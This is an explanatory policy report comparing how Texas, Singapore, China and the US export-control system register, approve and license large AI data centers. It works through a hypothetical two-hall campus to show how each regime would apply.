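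These retail rules apply to sites that connect on or after 3 December and don't change existing state-approved arrangements. FERC has 90 days to revise its transmission pricing policy and propose a rule, then another year to finish the rule. The law sets no size threshold and leaves FERC to define which customers the transmission rule covers, according to Coin Insider's *U.S. Enacts Law Requiring New Transmission Pricing Rules for Crypto Miners*.

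None of these accounts mentions a duty to register. According to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*, new data centers need a plan to pay for their extra demand or build their own power supply. That requirement is a condition of service. Utilities will need to identify the customers that cause extra costs, so they will gather some of the facts a register would contain. But the records will be spread across many utilities, and the law seems to give nobody the job of combining them.

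States may still make grid access more like a planning decision. The new law lets them require data centers to bring new power generation, or award connections through competitive bidding, somewhat as Singapore allocates power to data centers.

### The grid operator as an approving authority

A large data center cannot run without electricity, and ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, hears about most projects before construction begins. It can also refuse to connect them, whereas neither California's permit-stage disclosure nor Finland's register would add any power to refuse a site. ERCOT therefore has better timing and more authority than any of the registers described so far.

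Texas has narrower grounds for refusing to connect a data center. SB 6 requires the commission to support business development, avoid grid investments that go unused, and keep the power supply reliable. A project with land, a deposit and a sound electrical design can meet those aims no matter who rents the building. Abbott's audit covered ownership, but he wanted that information for the legislature. Under his letter, a project can be denied for refusing to answer, but the letter doesn't specify which owners would be unacceptable. To refuse a data center because of who would use its chips, Texas would need another legal standard and officials able to apply it.

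ERCOT's authority over data centers is disputed. One critic quoted by Utility Dive called it "completely inappropriate" to let ERCOT directly regulate businesses that do not take part in the wholesale electricity market. Commission staff replied that delegated authority was enough, so the legislature did not need to grant the power explicitly. The staff had good technical reasons to want this power, since each large computing site adds to the risk of grid disturbances. Even so, in July the commission and ERCOT asked lawmakers to clarify their authority, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* (2026).

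The same recommendations included a duty for data centers to register with both bodies. ERCOT's queue lists requests, so a site that has run for years without expanding has no reason to be on it. Even a strict connection process would therefore leave the state without a full register of existing data centers.

Sites with their own power are a larger gap for anyone concerned with AI. Kern points to a Chevron power plant that will supply a Microsoft data center without using the grid. The pause made such projects more attractive, and lawyers writing on Mondaq advised developers in a hurry to consider ways to start operating without ERCOT. SB 6 covers some arrangements of this kind. If a large data center wants to take power directly from an existing stand-alone plant, ERCOT has 120 days to study the effect on the grid. The commission then has 60 days to approve the arrangement, set conditions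 or deny it, and if it misses that deadline, the arrangement counts as approved. A notice in the April 2026 Texas Register sets out the procedure. But the procedure is meant to stop data centers from taking power away from other customers, so it does not cover a new plant built together with the data center.

Gas-fired plants need air permits, so the environmental agency could be a second checkpoint. For eight weeks in the autumn, the two pauses nearly covered both kinds of site, but the agency had trouble enforcing its pause. The campaign groups FracTracker Alliance and Public Citizen found that some permits for data center construction were still going through. The agency suspended them, then shut down its automated filing system and asked for paper applications. An agency in this role needs to know which applications are for data centers, and a power plant's application may not make clear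 that the plant will serve one.

### Hall B in Texas

SB 6's threshold applies to the total load at a site, so the halls on the example campus count together. Hall A's 60 MW is below the threshold, but an extension of just over 15 MW would bring the site above it. Hall B would raise the total to 260 MW. The table assumes that the halls are on the ERCOT grid and that the operator applied for Hall B under the 2026 rules.

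| | Hall A (running) | Hall B (planned) |
|---|---|---|
| SB 6 entry requirements | None unless the site expands | Yes |
| Payments before connection | None | At least $100,000 for the study; $10 million deposit at the Batch Zero rate |
| Survey of 2026 | Exempt, because it has power | Must answer |
| Pause on taking power | Not affected | Applies |
| Cut-off during blackouts | Only if connected after 2025 | Yes, if connected at high voltage |

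Hall B's existing grid agreement would not exempt it from the pause, because ERCOT must separately authorize a site to take power. But Hall B has no building permit and might take two years or more to build, so a pause of a few months would do it little direct harm. Its investors would have more reason to worry about the next governor's moratorium. The pause would do much more harm to a finished 200 MW hall waiting to switch on, because its chips would lose value while idle.

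The operator, as the grid customer, would file the request and answer the questions. The AI company that rents the hall might appear in the audit if it had a controlling interest in the project, but the governor's questions do not cover tenants or chips. If the operator dropped the connection and built a gas plant for Hall B instead, it would probably avoid the SB 6 entry requirements as well, and Texas would learn of the hall mainly from an application to burn gas.

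## Singapore and China: governments that decide which new data centers are built

Singapore's government releases a limited amount of data center capacity and companies compete for it, so a developer can meet every published requirement and still be turned down. In Texas, by contrast, a developer with land, a deposit and a sound electrical design can normally expect to get a grid connection eventually. China's government steers new data centers towards chosen regions and reviews their energy use before construction. In 2025 it also began telling some of them which chips they could install.

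### Singapore's pause

Data centers used around 7 percent of Singapore's electricity in 2020, according to ITPro's *Why Singapore stopped building data centres*. In *Written reply to PQ on new data centres*, Chan (2021), then the trade minister, told Parliament that the government had approved 14 data centers on state-owned industrial land in the previous five years, with a total IT capacity of 768 MW. In the five years before that, it had approved 12, with a total of 307 MW. The average capacity per data center had therefore more than doubled, from about 26 MW to 55 MW.

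In response, the government stopped releasing state land for data centers and paused their development on existing state land. It told the industry in 2019. Chan's account came more than a year later, after a member of parliament asked whether there was a moratorium and on what terms, which suggests that few people outside the industry knew the details.

The pause did not stop projects that already had authorisation, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk and GDS for 80MW data center trial*, so capacity kept growing. In *Written reply to PQ on data centres*, Chan's successor, Gan (2022), put it at about 1,000 MW of IT capacity in 2021. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), reported more than 1,400 MW in February 2026. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing. The government awarded only about 80 MW by competition between those dates, so earlier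 approvals probably explain most of the increase, and a pause in approvals may take years to slow construction.

### The two calls for applications

Gan announced in January 2022 that the government had finished its review and would be "more selective". It has since held two competitions, known as calls for application. The Economic Development Board (EDB), which attracts investment, runs them jointly with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates communications.

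The table draws on the agencies' announcements: EDB (2022) for the pilot's launch, EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot data centre* (2023) for its result, and EDB's *Launch of second data centre* (2025) and *Four data centre proposals selected as part of second data centre* (2026) for the second call. The deadline for that call comes from Mondaq's *Singapore's Second Data Centre Call For Application*.

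| | Pilot call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 20 July 2022 | 1 December 2025 |
| Deadline for proposals | 21 November 2022 | 31 March 2026 |
| Winners announced | 14 July 2023 | 21 August 2026 |
| Proposals received | More than 20 | More than 20 |
| Capacity awarded | About 80 MW | 200 MW, 50 MW each |
| Winners | AirTrunk with ByteDance, Equinix, GDS, Microsoft | Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel Data Centres, ST Telemedia Global Data Centres |
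| Ratio of total to IT energy, at full load | 1.3 or better | 1.25 or better |
| Low-carbon energy | Applicants propose their own plans | At least 50 percent from eligible sources |

The agencies first proposed choosing at most three winners, with sites of 10 to 30 MW, according to Global Compliance News' *Singapore pilot call for application to build green data centres* (2022). They provisionally chose four instead and later made the awards final, according to IMDA's *Call for Application*.

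These competitions are slow. In July 2023 the agencies hoped to allocate more capacity within 12 to 18 months, but they took 37 months to choose the next winners. Construction then takes years. Equinix expects to open its 20 MW pilot site in the first quarter of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Equinix to build 6th data centre in Singapore with 348M investment* (2024). That is about three and a half years after the award. At the same pace, the 2026 winners would open in early 2030. The agencies will not review the need for a third call until 2028.

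Singapore's official total of more than 1.6 GW of existing capacity includes sites that have not been built. The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules* reports that the total includes the 200 MW allocated in August. eWeek's *Singapore's AI Infrastructure Push* notes that this allocation is provisional and that none of it is running yet. Anyone who used the total to estimate Singapore's computing power would overstate it by about a seventh.

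### How the agencies choose

The criteria cover sustainability, strategy and economics. On sustainability, applicants must meet the energy ratio in the table, obtain the top grade of Singapore's green building certificate and use efficient computers. The second call added a national standard for IT equipment and a list of eligible energy sources, including biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen and solar panels on the building's walls. On strategy, applicants explain how the project would strengthen Singapore as a technology hub. On economics, they state how much they will invest and what else they will contribute, such as research or training.

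Agencies can easily check whether a proposal meets the sustainability minimums, but they have to compare proposals under the other two headings. EDB says only that the agencies assess applications "holistically" and publishes no weights, so an applicant cannot tell whether a better energy ratio would make up for a smaller research program. The agencies' reasons for their awards give some clues about what they value. In 2023 they praised winners for adding undersea cable capacity, bringing AI and other high-performance computing to Singapore, and making economic commitments beyond the buildings themselves. In 2026 they again cited AI computing, along with research partnerships and green energy.

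AI has become a reason to approve a data center. The pilot's criteria covered connectivity and technology in general, but in the second call Singapore asked applicants to show how they would strengthen the country as a hub for AI. According to Mondaq, applicants also had to show how they would use AI to run the building, for instance to predict equipment failures.

The announcements give the number of proposals but not which companies lost, how they ranked or why they lost, and they don't mention an appeal process. A losing company can wait for another call or approach EDB through the Strategic Digital Infrastructure Scheme, a separate route for projects with "transformative and outsized" benefits. EDB's announcement of the second call gives no capacity limit or deadline for this scheme. A company with enough to offer may be able to negotiate directly instead of waiting for the next call.

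### Licences for existing sites

Until recently, Singapore controlled new capacity much more tightly than existing data centers. It relied mainly on certificates, grants and tax allowances to make existing sites more efficient. On 7 October 2026 Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill, which requires operators of large sites, new or existing, to hold a licence.

The law creates two licences, both issued by IMDA. The threshold for each is based on the site's "critical IT load", the maximum power the building can supply to its computers and network equipment, so an operator cannot avoid a licence by leaving racks empty.

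| | Efficiency licence | Security licence |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 3 MW or more | 10 MW or more |
| Sites covered | All uses, with exemptions | Colocation and cloud data centers |
| Main duties | Meet energy efficiency standards; report regularly | Protect against attacks and failures; plan for recovery; report incidents |
| Also covers | | Cloud companies that earn S$100 million a year from users in Singapore |

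Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) exempts some sites from the efficiency licence, including government data centers on government premises and university data centers dedicated to research. The Straits Times reports that about two-thirds of the country's roughly 70 data centers will need the security licence, but The Business Times' *Singapore tables Digital Infrastructure Bill following industry feedback, pledges to streamline implementation* gives the same share for the two licences together.

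IMDA can refuse, suspend or revoke a licence. When it considers an efficiency licence, it must look at the operator's experience and the site's energy and water efficiency. It may also consider where the energy comes from and how important the applicant's business is to the economy, according to MDDI's *Public Consultation on Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026). In principle, IMDA could therefore refuse to license a running data center because it does too little for Singapore. It can refuse a security licence if it believes granting one would threaten national security.

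Officials do not seem to intend mass closures. Existing operators have six months to apply, and those that apply in time may keep running while IMDA decides. The Straits Times' *Data centre operators seek adequate time to meet green targets* reports that operators will need licences by mid-2027. The government has promised older buildings more time to meet the efficiency standards but has not said how much. The amount matters because an operator cannot easily replace the cooling system of a hall full of working computers.

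The law also lets officials check what they are told. They can demand information from anyone they have reason to believe is running a data center, and the Bill, unlike Finland's, contains powers to enter premises. The maximum penalty for most breaches is S$1 million or 10 percent of the licensee's annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher, according to CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability*.

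The pilot rules covered an "existing DC seeking expanded capacity", so a licensed operator that wants more megawatts apparently has to compete for them like a newcomer. But in September the digital ministry, MDDI, told Parliament that additional capacity could come from new buildings or from upgrading existing ones. How much an upgrade yields depends on whether the government limits the power of the whole facility or only its IT power. If a site that draws 60 MW improves its energy ratio from 1.6 to 1.3, the power available for computers rises from 37.5 MW to about 46 MW under a whole-facility limit. Under an IT limit, the operator saves electricity but gains no room for computers. In announcing the two calls, the government gave capacity in megawatts without specifying which type of power it meant.

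### The example campus in Singapore

Hall A would need both licences, because it is well above 10 MW and houses another company's computers. Its ratio of total to IT energy is about 1.1, which is better than even the second call required, although cooling would take more energy in Singapore's climate. It would not need a capacity award unless it expanded.

Hall B would need an award even with its grid agreement. At 200 MW, it would have taken all the capacity in the second call. The operator could hope for special treatment under the strategic scheme or build a smaller hall. With 50 MW, as each winner received in 2026, Hall B would hold about 36,000 H100s instead of 143,000, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 96 days instead of 24. The smaller hall would also fall below the 2023 American reporting threshold at 16-bit precision. Singapore's power limits therefore also limit the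 size of AI clusters, although nobody designed them for that purpose.

The agencies would probably know more about Hall B than any authority described so far would at the same stage. The operator would have to explain in its proposal how the hall would serve AI, and naming the tenant would help its case. But an operator could promise AI computing before it had a customer, and the published criteria do not require a list of chips.

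Hall A's licensing would change if the AI company ran it. According to MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), data centers that an operator uses solely for internal purposes do not need the security licence. A company that trained its own models there would need only the efficiency licence. If it also sold access to those models, IMDA would have to decide whether it was providing a cloud service. The exemption makes sense for a law about disruption to customers, since a failed training run does not interrupt services such as banking apps, but it would be a serious gap in a law meant to protect advanced models from theft.

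### Displacement to Johor

Companies that could not build in Singapore could build across the strait in Johor, the southernmost state of peninsular Malaysia. pv magazine's *Malaysia restricts non-AI data centers, citing energy concerns* (2026) says that the moratorium redirected the largest cloud companies to Malaysia. It cites an analysis by the law firm White & Case, which calls Johor the fastest-growing data center hub in Southeast Asia and expects it to hold 60 percent of Malaysia's capacity by 2030.

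That share shows how important Johor has become within Malaysia, but not how much of its growth Singapore caused. Malaysia's plentiful land, low construction costs and cheap electricity would have attracted some of these projects anyway, and Singapore's pause probably sped up the move.

Singapore's government does not treat all of this as a loss, and in 2023 it praised the winning proposals for linking sites in Singapore with data centers abroad that would complement the country's own capacity. Companies can put work that needs a fast response in Singapore and large training runs somewhere cheaper. Under the new law, a foreign cloud company with enough revenue from users in Singapore needs a security licence even if its machines are elsewhere. The efficiency licence applies only to data centers in Singapore, so only Malaysian rules limit how inefficient one in Johor can be.

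Malaysia has since become selective too, with new restrictions on data centers that are not for AI. Thailand froze approvals of new data centers in 2026 while it wrote national standards, according to The Straits Times. If more neighbours do the same, companies will have fewer places to build, but the strictest government in a region can still push projects into the other countries.

### China's hubs and energy reviews

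China divides the decision among several authorities. A private company normally files its project with the local planning authority, while a government-funded project needs approval. A company that sells data center services also needs a telecoms licence.

The energy review is a stronger control on private projects. Under 2023 rules from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, a project that will use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year must pass this review before construction starts. That is a steady draw of about 570 kW, close to the size at which European operators must report. Provincial and local authorities carry out most of the reviews, so the officials judging a project often work for a government that wants the investment.

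China's central government also plans where data centers should go. In February 2022 the NDRC and other agencies completed the plan for a program called "East Data, West Computing", with eight hub regions. Some are near big eastern cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. Others, such as Inner Mongolia, Gansu, Ningxia and Guizhou, have cheaper land and power. A December 2023 policy aimed to put more than 60 percent of new computing capacity in the hubs by the end of 2025.

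This planning did not prevent overbuilding. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media reports that up to 80 percent of newly built computing resources were unused. In July Reuters put utilization at 20 to 30 percent and counted more than 100 cancelled projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023. It also reported that the NDRC was assessing data centers nationwide, and that the industry ministry was working with the three state telecoms companies on a network to pool and sell surplus computing power. The network's managers will need to know each site's total and unused capacity. The network could therefore produce a more useful record of computing capacity than the electricity registers in Europe and California, at least for the sites that join.

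### The instruction on foreign chips

Reuters reported in November 2025, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese government had told new data centers with any state funding to use only AI chips made in China. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along. Reuters could not establish whether the instruction covered the whole country or only some provinces.

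It could still affect many data centers. Reuters found that AI data centers in China had attracted more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021, and that most data centers there had received some form of state support. Some projects stopped before construction began, including one in a northwestern province that would have used Nvidia chips.

Most rules use a date to decide whether a half-built site counts as existing or planned. The Chinese instruction uses the percentage completed. This makes some economic sense because companies usually install chips late, after the power and cooling are ready. A developer whose project is less than 30 percent complete may have ordered chips but will seldom have installed many, so changing suppliers costs less than it would at a nearly finished site. The change is still expensive if engineers have designed the cooling and network around one company's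 machines, or if the developer has paid a deposit.

The reports did not explain how to measure completion. Builders could count money spent, floor area or racks installed and get very different answers. On a campus, the result would also depend on what counts as one project. If the example campus were in China with state funding and officials judged each hall separately, Hall B would have to give up its foreign chips. Hall A is finished and might not be covered, since the instruction applied to new projects. If officials judged the two halls together by power, the campus would be about 23 percent complete, and Hall A might have to remove 43,000 working chips.

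Deciding case by case on sites that are further along in construction avoids the worst waste, since officials can let an almost finished hall open as planned. But it also makes the outcome unpredictable for developers and lenders, and it favors companies with good political connections. A published rule could have let a project keep foreign chips delivered before a certain date while it bought Chinese ones for later phases. That would have been more predictable, but it would also have encouraged companies to rush in foreign chips before the deadline.

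To enforce the instruction, officials need to know which chips are in each hall, which none of the registers in the earlier sections record. China could demand this information because it was partly funding the data centers, much as Singapore could stop construction in 2019 because it controlled the land. A government that neither owns the land nor funds the construction would normally need a law to demand the information or stop the building.

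### Is central selection worth it?

Singapore has the stronger case for choosing among projects, because it has little land and limited power. CNA reports that Tan Kiat How, the minister who took the 2026 law through Parliament, said the aim "must be greater value from the capacity that we host". If the government approved every sound proposal in order of arrival, early applicants could use up the power before better projects appeared. Auctioning the capacity would be more transparent, but the highest bidder might not bring research or jobs.

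Selecting projects also lets the government plan their sites and power supply together. All four winners of the second call will build on Jurong Island, where the government has set aside about 20 hectares for a data center park that could eventually support 700 MW, according to eWeek. They can share energy storage and utilities there, which would be hard if each company chose its own location.

Under the new law, IMDA can also make the winners' promises conditions of their licences, and operators that fail to deliver the promised investment, jobs or research may face enforcement, according to a Chinese-language report in The Business Times. Without this, the competition would reward companies for exaggerating. Vague promises will still be hard to enforce, because a regulator can measure an energy ratio but would struggle to prove that a company had failed to strengthen Singapore as a hub.

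Critics of central selection can point out that all four companies chosen in 2026 already had data centers in Singapore. Digital Realty had three, Equinix five, ST Telemedia six and Keppel eight, according to The Business Times' *Digital Realty, STT GDC among data centre operators awarded 50 MW*. Together they run 22 of the country's roughly 70 sites. Equinix had also won in the pilot, according to The Straits Times' *Four operators approved to expand data centres; 200MW of new capacity allocated*. Keppel has 1,900 MW of power generation on Jurong Island, which few newcomers could match.

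None of this proves favoritism, since established operators may have made the best proposals, and a government worried about reliability has good reason to value a record of running data centers locally. Outsiders cannot check whether the best proposals won, because the agencies publish neither the scores nor the losing proposals. The second call's timetable may also have helped companies that already knew the agencies. Registration of interest closed on 5 December 2025, four days after the launch, according to EDB's *Launch of second data centre call for application*.

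China and Singapore made opposite mistakes, if Singapore made one at all, though China's idle data centers are often taken as a warning against planning. Chinese local governments competed for projects, often with public money, and the central plan set targets for where to build without ensuring there were customers. Singapore has released so little capacity that idle data centers are a small risk, and companies have taken their projects to Johor instead. Members of Singapore's parliament worried in October that the new licences would drive more investment to regional rivals.

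Secrecy is a problem in both countries. Developers in China learned from unpublished government instructions about a foreign-chip rule that could leave them with equipment they can't use, and losing bidders in Singapore learn little that would help them next time. Singapore could publish the weights of its criteria before a call and anonymous scores afterwards without giving up any control over who builds. China's rule would be harder to publish because foreign governments and chip makers would also read it.

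## United States approval of data centers abroad that buy American chips

The United States can decide whether a data center in Malaysia or Saudi Arabia may have Nvidia's chips, though it cannot refuse the data center a building permit or a grid connection. A company could win one of Singapore's capacity awards and still need US approval to install the chips. Over two years, BIS, the agency that proposed the 2024 reporting rule for American clusters, has gone from approving individual operators to planning caps on whole countries, and now to asking who is renting the chips.

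### Jurisdiction through the chip

American export law still applies to a controlled product after it leaves the country. A company may need a licence to ship a chip from the United States, send it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country. BIS also claims authority over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology, most of which TSMC manufactures in Taiwan. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), this authority continues after a foreign company builds the chip into its own server. A Malaysian operator with no American owners or customers can therefore be subject to American law because its servers contain these chips.

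BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. For the H100 at 16-bit precision this gives

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP.

The result is the same at 8 bits, because the speed doubles when the numbers are half as long, so TPP avoids the ambiguity in the 2023 reporting threshold. The main category of controlled chips starts at 4,800 TPP, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). On the example campus, Hall A holds about 680 million TPP and Hall B would hold about 2.3 billion.

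### The validated end-user program of 2024

An exporter normally applies for a licence to supply a particular customer. In October 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, 2024) also let data center operators that passed a single review receive chips and other controlled equipment at named sites without further licences. BIS adapted this from an older program for companies in China and India, including Applied Materials and a Boeing composites plant in Tianjin. The new version was open to data centers in any country where advanced chips needed a licence, except countries under an American arms embargo, such as China.

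An applicant had to give BIS:

- a list of current and potential customers, unless the law forbade it or there were exceptional circumstances
- an account of its dealings with organisations on American sanctions and export blacklists
- a description of the site's physical and computer security, including which employees could enter the building or log in to the machines
- the layout of the network and the names of its service providers
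- the amount of computing power that each type of use required
- a plan for keeping banned suppliers and equipment out

A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, chaired by Commerce, decided on applications, according to BIS's background notes. The committee could ask for an inspection before approval. It considered whether the applicant agreed to later visits by American officials and whether the host country's government had given assurances that the technology would be safe there. The applicant's own government had to approach the Commerce and State departments to give these assurances.

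Approval came as a letter with conditions that depended on the risk. The operator might have to refuse access to anyone working for a blacklisted company, or limit the computing power it sold to customers from certain countries. By 15 January and 15 July each year, the operator had to report its inventory of controlled equipment, when each item arrived and who received it, how it used its computing power, and what each customer did with theirs. None of the registers in the earlier sections records both the chips and the customers' names.

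An unsuccessful applicant could still apply for ordinary licences, so a refusal did not close the data center or cut off its chip supply. Operators accepted inspections and reporting in return for faster deliveries. BIS could revise, suspend or revoke an approval. It expected ten applications under the rule and does not seem to have announced how many it approved.

The program suited a cloud company that owned both its building and its machines better than it suited colocation. An approved company could use the chips only at its "own facility", and a tenant like the one on the example campus only rents its halls. BIS could perhaps have treated a rented hall as the tenant's facility, but it did not explain in the rule how it would do so.

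### The diffusion rule of January 2025

In its last week, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) describes. It exempted 18 allies, including Japan, France and the United Kingdom, and capped exports to about 120 other countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025).

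The rule also divided the validated end-user program in two. Companies based in the United States or a close ally could apply for a universal authorization, which let them build in many countries after one approval. They had to keep most of their AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and could place only a small share in any one other country. Other operators could apply for a national authorization. According to the government bulletin *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, the national authorization was for data center operators that owned their computing capacity, so it would have excluded the operator of the example campus.

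BIS could have checked the shares only if each company declared its capacity worldwide, so the universal authorization would have required something close to a global register of the largest cloud companies' chips. The register would have covered only companies that applied, and a company that built only at home or in exempt countries would have had little reason to apply.

Applicants for either authorization also had to meet written security standards. Under *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* (CustomsMobile), they had to show a record of running large data centers securely, obeying export law and respecting human rights, or a credible plan to do so. Companies had 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year to comply with three of its security paragraphs, according to BIS (2025).

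Small orders were exempt. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts the allowance for a low-volume order at more than twice 12 million TPP. In H100s, that is

24,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1,500 chips

or somewhat more. A university or a start-up could have bought a useful cluster under this allowance. Hall B would have needed almost a hundred times as many chips, so outside the exempt countries its tenant would have depended on an authorization or a licence.

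The rule never came into use. After protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The replacement took 18 months, during which the old text stayed in the regulations and companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

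### What remained, and the Gulf deals

BIS went back to enforcing the controls that predated the diffusion rule. These required a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to any company anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

The Trump administration negotiated over large projects in the Gulf instead of setting a general limit. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements under the department's supervision. A GB300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so each approval covered at least half of Hall B's computing power.

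As in the 2024 program, Washington vets a named company and then monitors it. But the 2024 program had published criteria and standard reporting requirements, which any operator could read before applying. A negotiated deal can be stricter or looser, and companies in other countries can't easily tell what they would have to offer to get the same terms.

The Emirates have since gained something closer to a standing arrangement. BIS announced in July 2026 that it was easing controls for the country. Since November, shipments there have needed a licence unless the transaction involves only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

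The remaining controls did not stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad, a gap that Egan and Heim had described in 2023. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of this to data centers that companies built there to serve Chinese customers. According to the article, smugglers probably also sent some of the chips on to China.

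### The remote access rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 BIS put its replacement rule into force. It formally abolished the diffusion rule and the data center validated end-user program, but the older program for China and India remains in place. BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government.

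A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country. That is about 760 H100s, or roughly one megawatt of facility power. The limit seems to apply to all such customers of a data center together, so ten Chinese firms with 80 chips each would exceed it. Sites that pool their computers over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large customer among linked sites. The rule does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. The company could not easily train a very large model that way, since 760 H100s would need about 12 years for a run of 10²⁶ operations, but it could run models that are already trained.

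The rule also counts computing power that a customer from another country uses to train models for a Chinese company. The one broad exception covers systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops. A supplier must report to BIS to use this exception.

To show that it did not know of a forbidden use, the supplier must find out whether the data center checks who owns and controls its customers. If the data center will not or cannot answer, BIS will presume that the supplier knew, according to Holland & Knight. National Law Review describes a failure to answer more mildly, as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before shipping. Either way, Nvidia or the company that assembles the servers has to question data centers about their customers on BIS's behalf. Heim and colleagues wanted cloud companies to do similar customer checks, but the hardware seller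 has never had direct access to a data center's customer accounts and will depend on what the operator tells it.

BIS also added a licence requirement for all advanced chips going to five countries where it sees a high risk of smuggling: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier files a monthly report listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. From these reports, BIS will build up a list of the chips going to American companies in the five countries, by buyer and destination. It has never had such a list for clusters in the United States.

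Suppose that the example campus stood in Malaysia, with Hall A's chips installed before the rule took effect:

| Tenant | Hall A (running) | Hall B (planned) |
|---|---|---|
| American, no customers from China or embargoed countries | No licence | No licence; supplier reports monthly |
| Malaysian, no such customers | No licence while the chips and their use stay the same | Licence needed |
| Either, renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | Licence needed to continue or begin | Licence needed |

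Whether a data center needs a licence for American chips depends mostly on the tenant's nationality. In the halls that Keppel, Equinix and the other winners are about to build in Singapore, the requirement applies to whoever owns the chips. A Singaporean landlord might therefore need no licence if its tenant is American, and an American landlord might need one if its tenant is Singaporean. BIS reviews applications case by case and considers how well the country's own export controls work.

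### Chips delivered before the rule

A government that controls chip sales has the most influence over an operator that is waiting for a delivery. BIS cannot take chips back once they are running, and under the 2024 program it had no conditions to impose on an operator that never applied. Even an approved operator's duties could lapse, because the conditions attached to a type of chip ended if BIS later decided that those chips no longer needed a licence, although past records stayed open to review.

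The November rule tries to extend BIS's authority to installed chips in two ways. First, BIS treats a change from a permitted to a forbidden use as a new transfer within the country, even if the chips stay in the same rack. If the tenant of Hall A rents spare capacity to a Chinese company next year and passes the threshold, it will need a licence, whether or not it was the original importer. Suppliers must warn new customers about this, but a company that received its chips before 19 November may never have been warned.

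Second, data centers that already provided more than the threshold to companies from the restricted countries have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This shows the method's limits, because the clearest threat to an operator whose data center is already full is that it will not get its next chips. That threat is serious for a company that replaces its machines every few years, but much weaker for one that plans to run its present chips until they wear out.

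The legal basis for the deadline is also uncertain. WilmerHale found that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its regulations, because the provider sends the customer no product, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such services but has not become law. An operator challenging the rule could ask why BIS wanted new powers if it already had them. BIS can answer that it is regulating what happens to a controlled product, as it always has. This answer is fairly good for a new shipment but weaker for a chip that has been in the same building since 2024.

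BIS also says that its 2023 rule already required a licence for chips exported for a Chinese company that would remotely use more than half of a data center's computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The claim will have surprised some operators, since renting to Chinese customers had appeared lawful for years. If companies fear prosecution more than self-reporting, they may disclose information about existing clusters that no other rule requires.

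### The bills in the defense package

Congress is close to adding to these powers. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed in early December 2026 to include three bills in the annual defense authorization act. Congress had not yet passed the package.

The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require advanced chips sent abroad to carry a mechanism that tracks their location or monitors the buyer's inventory. The version that a House committee passed would also make chip makers report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. BIS could use location data to check that a chip sold to a Malaysian data center was still there, but not to find out who was using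 it, which the November rule depends on.

The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also has provisions against remote use of chips in overseas data centers, which the White House added, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Depending on the final wording, these provisions might supply the legal authority that WilmerHale found doubtful. The third bill, the Match Act, would press allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China.

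Chip makers had objected that location tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Nvidia then announced that it would require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for government audits. This considerably weakens the objection, at least for large customers that run Nvidia's software and do not want to deceive it.

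### Objections

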